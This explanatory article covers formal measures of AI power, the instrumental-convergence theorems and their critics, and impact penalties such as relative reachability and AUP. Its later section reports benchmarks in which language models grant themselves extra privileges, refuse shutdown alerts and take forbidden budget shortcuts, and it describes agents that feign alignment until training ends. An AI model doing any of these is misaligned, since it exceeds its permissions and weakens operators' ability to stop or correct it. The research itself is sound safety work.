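Turner and colleagues point out that an unusual choice of D can give a shut-down agent the highest possible POWER. Suppose the scrapyard stands for permanent shutdown, and the loading bay now contains three lorries, each going to a different town and never returning. With uniform random rewards, the loading bay has a POWER of 3/4 and the scrapyard 1/2. But if D contains only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 per step in the scrapyard and 0 anywhere else, the scrapyard has a POWER of 1 and the loading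 bay has 0.

Shutdown can have the higher POWER under a less extreme distribution too. Turner shows that POWER under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of POWER under each. If the robot's goal is to sit in the scrapyard with probability θ, and is otherwise drawn from the uniform distribution, the scrapyard has POWER 0.5 + 0.5θ and the loading bay 0.75(1 − θ). These are equal at θ = 0.2, so anyone who thinks θ is higher than that should, on this measure, regard being scrapped as the more powerful position.

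This doesn't seem to be a mistake in the formula, since an agent that wants only to be switched off is well placed once it has been switched off. But a designer can't use POWER to find out which abilities matter, and has to make that judgement when choosing D. Turner and colleagues respond by comparing each distribution with versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states. Their claims about "most" goals are about those versions.

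One reader of Harris's post questioned averaging over goals, because a superhuman paperclip-making machine might be useless for any other purpose and people would still call it powerful. Harris replied that such a machine would probably first turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would have high POWER because it would be equally useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins. The machine would then use up that POWER making paperclips, until few other options were left. This reply explains why the machine's surroundings would have high POWER, but leaves open how to score a machine that could never pursue other goals.

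A separate doubt concerns the use of reward functions to represent goals. In a May 2023 note at the top of the forum post, Turner calls it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward. In reinforcement learning, reward adjusts an agent's behaviour during training, and the trained agent need not aim at reward. The criticism applies most strongly to predictions about what trained systems will try to do. A designer who uses POWER just as a measure needs reward functions only to list things that somebody might want done.

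### Agents that cannot use their options

Attainable utility assumes optimal play, so POWER can greatly overstate what an agent is able to do. Turner and colleagues remark that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery, even though some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning ticket.

Their example is an environment with 10^(10^10) actions, which can be pictured as keypad codes. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the codes lead to one final outcome and half to another. On the right, one code leads to a third outcome, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying codes at random will almost certainly never find the two codes that lead to the third and fourth outcomes.

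In an appendix, Turner and colleagues therefore define a sub-optimal version of POWER. A function, pol, maps each goal to the policy the agent would actually follow, informally the best one it knows of. The value of that policy replaces the optimal value in the average. Before the agent has learned anything, it acts at random for every goal and scores 1/2 at the starting point. Once it knows everything except the two special codes, it can choose among three outcomes and scores 3/4. With full knowledge it scores 5/6. The partly informed agent scores 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, where it can reach only the fifth outcome. This is the reverse of the two sides' order under optimal play.

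An agent can therefore gain this kind of POWER just by learning, even if its surroundings stay the same. The sub-optimal version also helps with another objection from the discussion of Harris's post, that babies should have more power than adults because every decision in a finite life closes off some options. Harris accepted the reasoning and suggested testing it with an agent that dies after a fixed number of turns. A baby can't carry out most of the plans theoretically open to it, so a measure that uses its actual policies would give it much less power than an adult.

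The paperclip machine scores low on the sub-optimal version of POWER. If it follows the same policy whatever goal is used in the calculation, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, its score is the average reward of a single state, the same as for the robot in the scrapyard. That score would mislead a designer trying to detect a dangerous single-minded system. Ordinary POWER at least reflects the fact that a more flexible agent in the machine's position could do almost anything.

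### Maps of POWER in mazes

Except in the smallest environments, researchers estimate POWER by sampling. They draw a random goal, compute the optimal value of every state for it, and repeat. Turner's bound on the sampling error implies that, with rewards between 0 and 1, about 740 goals are enough to get within 0.05 of a state's true POWER with 95% probability, and about 18,500 are enough to get within 0.01. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of states, but each goal takes longer to solve in a larger environment. Gladstone AI's open-source software, POWERplay, computes such estimates.

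Harris used this approach to map POWER on grids where an agent can step to a neighbouring open cell or stay put, with a random reward between 0 and 1 in each cell. On a 3×3 grid, the centre scored higher than the corners. In a maze with a very short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01), junctions scored highest, followed by corridors and then dead ends. The theory predicts this order. At γ = 0, only the next step counts, so an agent in a dead end has two choices (go back or stay) and a POWER of 2/3. POWER rises to 3/4 in a corridor, where the agent has three choices, and to 4/5 where three passages meet and it has four.

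When Harris raised γ to 0.99, POWER became highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze, and many of the local junctions lost their advantage. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the far corner of the maze is at least ten steps away, while from the other no cell is more than seven steps away. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at either junction, but a far-sighted agent has more at the central one. The same shift from many local peaks to a few central ones appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

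This concentration reflects the ranking of cells more than the size of the differences between them. The bound for states that can reach each other implies that neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and in the limit γ = 1 every cell of such a maze has the same POWER. Harris's animation of the change scales its colours from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so a bright centre can represent a very small difference in POWER.

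Harris also reports that POWER rises everywhere as the horizon lengthens. This holds on these grids because the agent can stay in any good cell it finds, but it doesn't hold in every environment. In one of Turner's examples, the agent chooses between two states that lead to the same final state. With uniform rewards, its POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because the choice matters less and less.

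Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, into a maze with 31 open cells. The human agent first learned an optimal policy for each of its goals. The AI then learned its own best policies against the human agent's fixed ones. The two had statistically unrelated goals, and each of the 961 states was now a pair of positions. With γ = 0.1, the human agent in one cell had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor, but 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction. Across all the states, the POWER of the two agents had a correlation of −0.54, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other.

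When the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, a far-sighted AI (γ = 0.99) had its highest POWER in states where the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to seal it. The human's POWER was low in those states. The rule changed the correlation between the agents' POWER from −0.32 to −0.45. Harris and simonsdsuo say that signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they did not publish the data for the values in between.

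Another objection to treating power as a range of options is that an agent can sometimes gain by giving options up. A car buyer who publicly and irrevocably promises to pay no more than $5,000, for example, may get a better price. Harris answered that the result of such a sacrifice depends on the situation. In the corridor maze, the AI has to stand at the mouth of the corridor to trap the human, which restricts its own movements too. It had more POWER while it could still choose whether to go there.

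## Instrumental convergence: why many goals may favour gaining power

An agent that already has a goal may have no use for POWER. Whether agents will tend to gain power depends on how many goals make doing so worthwhile.

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few things help with almost any goal. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if survival isn't part of its goal. Money, energy and information are similarly useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many, perhaps all, of these things are forms of power or ways of getting it.

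### Three readings of the thesis

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis starts from the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a stronger one. Applied to power, "goal realisation" means that power would help with many goals. "Goal pursuit" means that many agents are likely to pursue power. "Catastrophic goal pursuit" means that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

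An agent can find power useful without pursuing it at every opportunity. Most people pursue some money, but very few try to take over the world. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power depends on the strongest of these claims. In Joseph Carlsmith's version, people will have strong incentives to build capable AI agents, safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans until humanity has lost control altogether. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects incentives to seek power to arise by default in systems that plan strategically towards bad objectives,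 but also takes seriously the possibility that developers could train this behaviour away without much difficulty. Some humans evolved to seek power, but nobody was trying to prevent that, as developers would be.

### One room on the left, three on the right

Turner and colleagues wanted to replace the informal argument with a theorem. A small example illustrates most of the idea. The factory robot comes to a fork, where it can go left to the scrapyard, which stands for permanent shutdown, or right to a hall with doors to the loading bay, the paint shop and the packing room. Only the scrapyard and these three rooms give reward, and the robot can never leave whichever one it enters. It doesn't discount future reward (γ = 1), so the extra step through the hall makes no difference.

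Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be distributed among the four rooms in 24 ways. The robot always heads for the room with the highest reward. That room is the scrapyard in 6 of the arrangements and one of the three rooms on the right in the other 18, so going right is optimal in three quarters of them.

The POWER of a junction with three doors was also 3/4 under uniform random rewards, and there is a reason the two values match. Let M be the best reward on the right. If the scrapyard's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it falls below M with probability M. The chance that going right is optimal is therefore the average value of M, which is also the hall's POWER.

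How often the robot goes right depends heavily on its patience. With γ = 0.5, the extra step through the hall halves the value of every room on the right, and the robot goes right in only 12 of the 24 arrangements. With γ = 0.3, it goes right in 6, so most arrangements favour the scrapyard.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

The general theorem compares sets of options. Turner and colleagues define an option as how much time the agent spends in each state if it follows a particular policy, with later time discounted. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. At the fork, swapping the scrapyard with the loading bay turns the only long-run option on the left into one of the three on the right.

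The proof uses the same swap on rewards. If a reward function makes the left strictly better, exchanging the rewards of the scrapyard and the loading bay makes the right strictly better. The exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each one that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour the right as favour the left.

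"Most reward functions" here means most of the versions of a reward function made by rearranging its values among states. Turner and colleagues call the set of these versions the function's orbit. In every orbit, at least half of the versions that strictly favour one side favour the side with more options. This is a count of versions, unweighted by how likely each one is. Designers choose reward functions for a reason rather than drawing them from an orbit, and Turner and colleagues warn that some versions may be much more likely to arise in practice than others.

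The theorem comes in two forms. One holds at every discount rate but requires a copy that matches the timing of every visit, which few environments provide. The fork doesn't satisfy it, because the robot reaches the scrapyard one step sooner than any room on the right. The other form assumes γ = 1 and compares only the states where the agent can end up in the long run. It implies that if an agent could settle in any of several states, then for each of those states, most reward functions make it optimal not to settle there. The robot can still pause in the middle of a room, because it can move on afterwards. But an agent that enters shutdown can never reach the alternatives, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown entirely. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open.

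Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a room with a vase and suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would remove options. This claim is about most reward functions, so it doesn't establish what any particular one favours. For example, a robot rewarded only for delivering a box will break a vase on its shortest route.

In some environments, gaining POWER is not the best route for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is a detour, and the factory robot can face a similar choice. Suppose it can go straight into a hall with doors to two rooms, or into a lobby with a door to a third room and a passage to the same hall. As γ approaches 1, the lobby's POWER approaches 3/4 and the hall's approaches 2/3. But if the robot discounts future reward slightly, it enters the lobby only when the third room is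 the best of the three, which is true for one third of goals. For the rest, going straight to the hall is quicker.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Real agents rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A decision rule takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. It is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if shuffling the parameter can turn a choice of A into a choice of B. If every parameter that leads to A has n shuffled versions that lead to B, and no two of these versions coincide, then in every orbit

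(number of parameters that lead to B) ≥ n × (number of parameters that lead to A)

At the fork, n is 3 because the robot's designer can swap the scrapyard's reward with that of any of the three rooms on the right. Since 6 arrangements favour the scrapyard, at least 18 must not. The result therefore guarantees the full three-to-one ratio, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only one-to-one.

Very simple rules satisfy the condition. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and selects A only if the number is 1. Another ignores its parameter and picks a final outcome at random. If the factory robot picks its final room at random, it goes right three times in four, although it has no goal. "Tending to seek power" in this sense can mean no more than ending up where most of the outcomes are. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always goes left, because that rule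 isn't retargetable.

It also matters whether the parameter sets rewards for actions or for outcomes. The video game Montezuma's Revenge begins with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose that every other action kills the player. If an agent is rewarded directly for its first action, four-fifths of the shuffled rewards favour something other than the ladder, so the agent will usually die. An agent rewarded instead for where it ends up will usually live, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts.

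An agent's skill limits how far anyone can retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli report that DQN, an early deep-learning agent, never finds its way out of the game's first room, whatever items the designers reward. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for a key if the key is worth more than a sword, and leave for the sword if the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can train an agent for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would strengthen as the methods improve.

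### Goals that training leaves open

Turner warned in a 2022 essay, which Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote, that a trained agent need not aim at reward. The retargeting theorem is compatible with this warning, because it needs only that changing the reward changes what the trained agent does. Turner and Tadepalli think it probably does, just as a person's priorities would shift if someone rewired what that person finds rewarding. But the warning does mean that a theorem about optimal policies for a reward function can't replace a theory of what training produces.

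Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to narrow this gap. They assume the agent learns a goal that is consistent with its behaviour in training but may differ from the training reward. They call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

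The factory example illustrates their argument. Suppose the robot trained in the old building and is now in a new wing, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training didn't determine how much its goal values each place in the new wing, so shuffling those values gives another goal compatible with training. If the robot can press an off switch or settle in any of nine rooms, every goal that favours the switch has nine shuffled versions that favour a room. Leaving ties aside, at least nine-tenths of the goals therefore lead it to avoid shutdown. With n rooms, this minimum is n/(n+1).

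The proof counts the reward for shutdown once, while a room gives reward on every visit. If a room is two steps away, the discounted visits add up to γ + γ² + ..., or γ/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 only if γ is above 0.5. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent has no access to familiar states. Their most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. The CoinRun agent's goal was a simple extension of what it had practised, which is hard to see as a random assignment of values to unfamiliar places. Krakovna and Kramar list all these assumptions and ask for work on how often they hold.

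*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds a way that training could favour power-seeking rather than just fail to rule it out. An agent with a misaligned goal might behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high reward it earned would reinforce the misaligned goal, and the agent would seek power more directly once it noticed that training was over. This account assumes that the agent has far-reaching goals and understands its own situation, neither of which the theorems require.

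### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. An agent has more options if it stays switched on, whether it wants to save the whales or help people drink more green tea. The argument for catastrophe also requires that such agents would take resources on a scale that disempowers humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad adds, citing the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

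Thorstad also objects that the counting argument can support the opposite conclusion. His example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can move through but never leave. If the scrapyard at the fork becomes a Dreamland of twelve connected rooms, the best of the fifteen rewards lies in Dreamland, on the left, in 12 out of every 15 arrangements, so most goals favour going there.

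If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting rooms as much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. Either way, the result depends on how finely the world is divided into states. A defender of the theorem can reply that shutdown leads to fewer meaningfully different outcomes than staying active. That is plausible, but it requires judging which differences matter, as a designer already does when choosing the goals for POWER.

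Thorstad's most direct objection is that the goals produced by shuffling the values an agent assigns to outcomes have no bearing on an agent that doesn't have those goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime but hardly changes the chance that a decent person commits one. Thorstad thinks an AI system that has learned reasonably well from reasonably good training data is in a similar position.

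This objection weakens any inference from "most goals" to "most agents". Krakovna and Kramar try to answer it by counting only goals that training could have produced, but they assume the goal is chosen at random from that set, so their argument is open to the same objection. Thorstad's own evidence about trained systems is thin, though. When told to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused a suggestion to give every living person tumours for research. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but not how an agent would behave in the middle of a long task.

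### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney, replying partly to earlier work by Thorstad and Gallow, asks what someone could predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. From each position it can bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from an unknown distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out none of the possible functions, and assigns zero probability to complete indifference.

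Part of the thesis holds under these weak assumptions. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the other's in every direction, as it might for an agent with more of some all-purpose resource, the random agent is certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits the first case, since a surviving agent could usually produce the same outcome as its own destruction by doing nothing.

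Real choices seldom work like this, because most actions close some options as they open others. Turner and colleagues relabel the outcomes, which allows more comparisons but weakens the conclusion. In one of Tarsney's examples, a single lottery gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The alternative is a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the single lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so the pair offers a relabelled copy plus a second lottery. Yet an agent prefers the single lottery if it likes outcome 1 more than outcome 2, and the pair if it likes outcome 2 more, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

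Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices. The proof compares two kinds of control, which we can illustrate with four rooms in the factory. One machine lets the robot rule out any one room and then sends it to one of the other three at random. Another sends the robot to a room of its choice with probability 1/2 and to each of the other three with probability 1/6.

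| Robot's goal | Rule out one room | Favour one room |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.833 |
| One room worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Average over uniform random rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A robot that is easy to please chooses the first machine because it mainly needs to avoid the one bad room, while a robot that is hard to please chooses the second. Comparing the machines by POWER requires a distribution of goals, and when rewards are uniformly distributed, their POWER is exactly equal.

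Tarsney's exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence would therefore predict most about an AI system so far ahead of others that it could realistically take control. It would predict much less in a world with many strong competitors, where grabbing power is risky and takes a lot of resources. One agent's power also needn't reduce anyone else's. If each friend in a group will happily accept whatever pizza another suggests, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way.

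### Tests on language models

Several benchmarks now test whether models seek power when they have the chance. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues published an early one, MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the player picks from a list of actions. A language model labelled the scenes in advance, noting among other things whether an action gives the player economic, physical or social power, and the benchmark adds up these labels over a playthrough. The labels record gains that a reader would recognise as power, not the number of options that remain open to the player.

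In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) follow Pan and colleagues in defining power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. They gave seven models the job of administering a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. Each run was one continuous conversation containing ten tasks, such as creating a user account that can only read log files. A model that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would count as seeking power. Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. The conditions varied whether the prompt threatened to terminate the model if it passed too few tests and whether it warned that someone would review the model's approach for shortcuts.

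A language model judged the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the flags. After a statistical correction, the power-seeking rate was 0% for Grok 4 Fast, 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.5% for GPT-5.2 and 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of the seven. Much of Gemini's score came from starting the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it, which Azarm and colleagues attribute more to confusion than to strategy. The threat of termination alone didn't increase power-seeking, as the uncorrected rate was 1% with it and 2% without it. The rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer.

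As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant cases, but it is less clear whether it would detect subtle ones. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test, and the human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks it had marked harmless. They found no missed cases in that sample and assumed there were none in the rest.

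The headline rates also exclude the behaviour closest to what the theorems describe, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately as resistance to goal modification. In some runs, the model received a security alert that instructed it to abandon its work and quoted a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The models' stated reason was mostly doubt that the message was genuine, which a careful human administrator might have shared. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of a drive to survive, but an operator who really needed to stop the system would have faced the same refusals.

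*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a test designed to find out why models take forbidden shortcuts. In one of its seven office-like tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. Across ten models, agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did in about 17% of their trials.

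The differences between versions of the same task are more informative than the total. Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 trials when the permitted route was open, and in 37 of 210 when that route was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, they took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task. This is what one would expect if models sometimes gain resources because the resources are useful. However, it is evidence about usefulness for a particular task, and doesn't show that a model favours the same means across many different final goals.

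Instrumental reasoning became less common in one small open model over the course of its training, although reinforcement learning might be expected to strengthen such tendencies because it rewards success. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of the model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown or copying itself. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46% early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. The final fall below the starting level was statistically significant, but the height of the peak is uncertain because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers there. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding,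 where extra resources or a longer life would have gained the model nothing, so the theorems give little reason to expect a rise.

All the models in these three studies date from May 2026 or earlier, and more capable ones have come out since. The tests were also short and gave the models little to gain. The results are better evidence of how these models tend to behave than of how an agent would behave if it had a realistic chance of the near-absolute power that Tarsney describes.

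### What an impact penalty needs

A designer has reason to penalise gains in power if power is useful for some tasks that people will actually set, and if an agent will sometimes take more of it than its designers would like. The budget task is one example. The designer doesn't have to believe that most agents would disempower humanity. If power is useless for a given task, the agent has no reason to acquire it, so the penalty will rarely affect what the agent does. The case for penalising losses of ability depends even less on the thesis, since the delivery robot breaks the vase to save a step and gains no power by doing so.

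Tarsney's result limits how general the penalty can be. An agent that takes a key that opens a fourth door and closes none gains power on any reasonable measure. But when an agent trades one kind of control for another, as with the two machines, whether it gains or loses power depends on which goals we choose to measure against.

Turner's warning about reward also applies to penalties. A planner that calculates and maximises the penalised reward will account for the penalty wherever it goes, but an agent trained on that reward may learn only habits that kept the penalty low in the old building. Its training may not have determined how much it values staying weak in the new wing, just as it did not determine how much it values everything else there.

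## Turning a measure into a penalty: baseline, direction and scale

To turn a measure of ability into a penalty on changes in ability, the designer has to choose what to compare the agent's situation with, decide whether gains count as well as losses, and scale the result to suit the task reward. Researchers tested these choices in small grid worlds in 2018 and 2019 and found that a badly designed penalty can make an agent do damage that it would not have done without one.

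### Relative reachability

Perhaps the simplest thing to ask about an agent's abilities is which states it can still get to, and how quickly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x,y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If γ = 0.9, a state one certain step away has a reachability of 0.9. The agent's present state has 1, and a state it can never get to has 0. With γ = 1, distance stops mattering, and reachability is just the probability of ever arriving.

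A first attempt at a penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, so that the penalty grows as it becomes harder for the agent to return there. With γ = 1, this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a world where a box blocks the agent's way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It could push the box back from there but would then be standing on the wrong side of it, so it still couldn't return exactly to the starting state. Both routes incur the full penalty, and the agents took the short one.

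Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one:

d(s,b) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x of max(Reach(b,x) − Reach(s,x), 0)

Here s is the agent's state, b is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero. At the three-door junction with γ = 1, a robot that waits can still reach all four states (the junction and the three rooms). If it enters the loading bay, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4. In the box world, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. Agents with this penalty took the longer route.

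If each vase can be whole or broken independently of the others, relative reachability penalises breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, breaking two makes three quarters unreachable, and breaking a hundred makes almost all of them unreachable.

Comparing states one at a time also detects when an agent loses access to one state but gains access to another. Suppose the robot bricks up the paint shop but opens a new door to the packing room. It can still choose among three outcomes, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits before and after, and a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. Relative reachability penalises the loss of the paint shop and does not offset this with the gain of the packing room. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that swaps a dish of sushi for a vase.

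### Attainable utility preservation

In most environments, many differences between states are trivial, and a plain average over states gives them the same weight as the important ones. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals that the agent has no instruction to pursue. If Qᵢ(s,a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after action a in state s, then

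Penalty(s,a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ over i of Qᵢ(s,∅)

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

In the junction example, with γ = 0.9, three auxiliary goals each give a reward of 1 per step in a different room. If the robot waits for a step, each goal has a Q-value of 8.1. If it enters the loading bay, the Q-value for the loading-bay goal rises to 9 and the other two fall to 0. The penalty is 0.9 + 8.1 + 8.1 = 17.1, the scale is 24.3, and the ratio is about 0.70. With λ = 0.5, entering the loading bay therefore reduces the robot's reward by about 0.35. Entering the scrapyard reduces it by the same amount, so the penalty can keep the robot from going through a door without good reason, but its choice of door depends only on the task reward.

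Relative reachability is the special case of this kind of sum in which each state has its own auxiliary goal, and the designer counts only decreases and divides by the number of states. Each goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches its state and nothing afterwards. The highest expected discounted reward for that goal is therefore the highest achievable average of γᴺ, which is the state's reachability.

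The AUP penalty is also related to POWER, which averages attainable utility over many goals. An action that helps with some goals and hinders others may leave that average unchanged. AUP adds up the absolute values of the changes, so gains can't cancel losses. The penalty per goal is therefore never smaller than the size of the change in average attainable utility, and it can be much larger.

### Why the penalty needs a scale

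Raw Q-values have no natural unit. An agent that receives a reward of 100 for every step on which a vase is standing will behave the same as one that receives 1, but its Q-values will be 100 times as large, and so will any penalty that uses them directly. A discount factor γ close to 1 also makes Q-values larger. With γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, a reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 250. If the reward for finishing the task is 1, a proportionally tiny change in the Q-value of an auxiliary goal could outweigh it.

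Dividing by Scale(s) turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could attain by waiting. If the agent loses all its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, this fraction is exactly 1. In the grid worlds, finishing the task had this effect, so the final step was worth 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never took it.

The division doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. Suppose an action would cut the attainable utility of an auxiliary goal from 10 to 0, a ratio of 1. Adding 9 to the reward for every step, whatever the agent does, doesn't change which policy is best, but with γ = 0.9 it adds 90 to both figures. The drop is now from 100 to 90, and the ratio is 0.1. Turner and colleagues suggest avoiding this by dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, such as a step across the hall. The designer could then read the result as a multiple of that action's penalty. Neither version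 balances the auxiliary goals against each other, so a goal with rewards in pennies still counts a hundred times as much as the same goal in pounds. This imbalance didn't arise in the grid worlds, because all the auxiliary rewards lay between 0 and 1.

### What to compare with

The starting state is the easiest baseline to define, but Amodei and colleagues had foreseen that it would make an agent resist other people's changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone. With relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, it took the dish away, because once the customer has eaten the sushi, no state with uneaten sushi is reachable. The cruder penalty,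 based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state, passed this test by accident. The agent could never return, so the penalty was always 1 and had no influence. Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a world where an agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to block a pallet moving towards a worker.

Another baseline is the course of events if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline has a different fault, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Once the vase is off the belt, the world differs from the baseline, in which the vase breaks, and the agent is penalised for the difference at every later step. Agents in both research groups'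 experiments collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoided this problem. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it, so the rescue puts no state out of reach and leaves nothing to offset. With γ below 1, the states with a broken vase are slightly further away than they would have been without the rescue, and this was enough to bring the offsetting back.

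Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is already part of the AUP formula. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so. After that, leaving the vase where it is counts as doing nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. The starting state is a sensible baseline if everything was in order when the agent arrived, and inaction throughout is sensible if everything would have ended up in order without the agent. The stepwise baseline is sensible if people and natural processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent has done.

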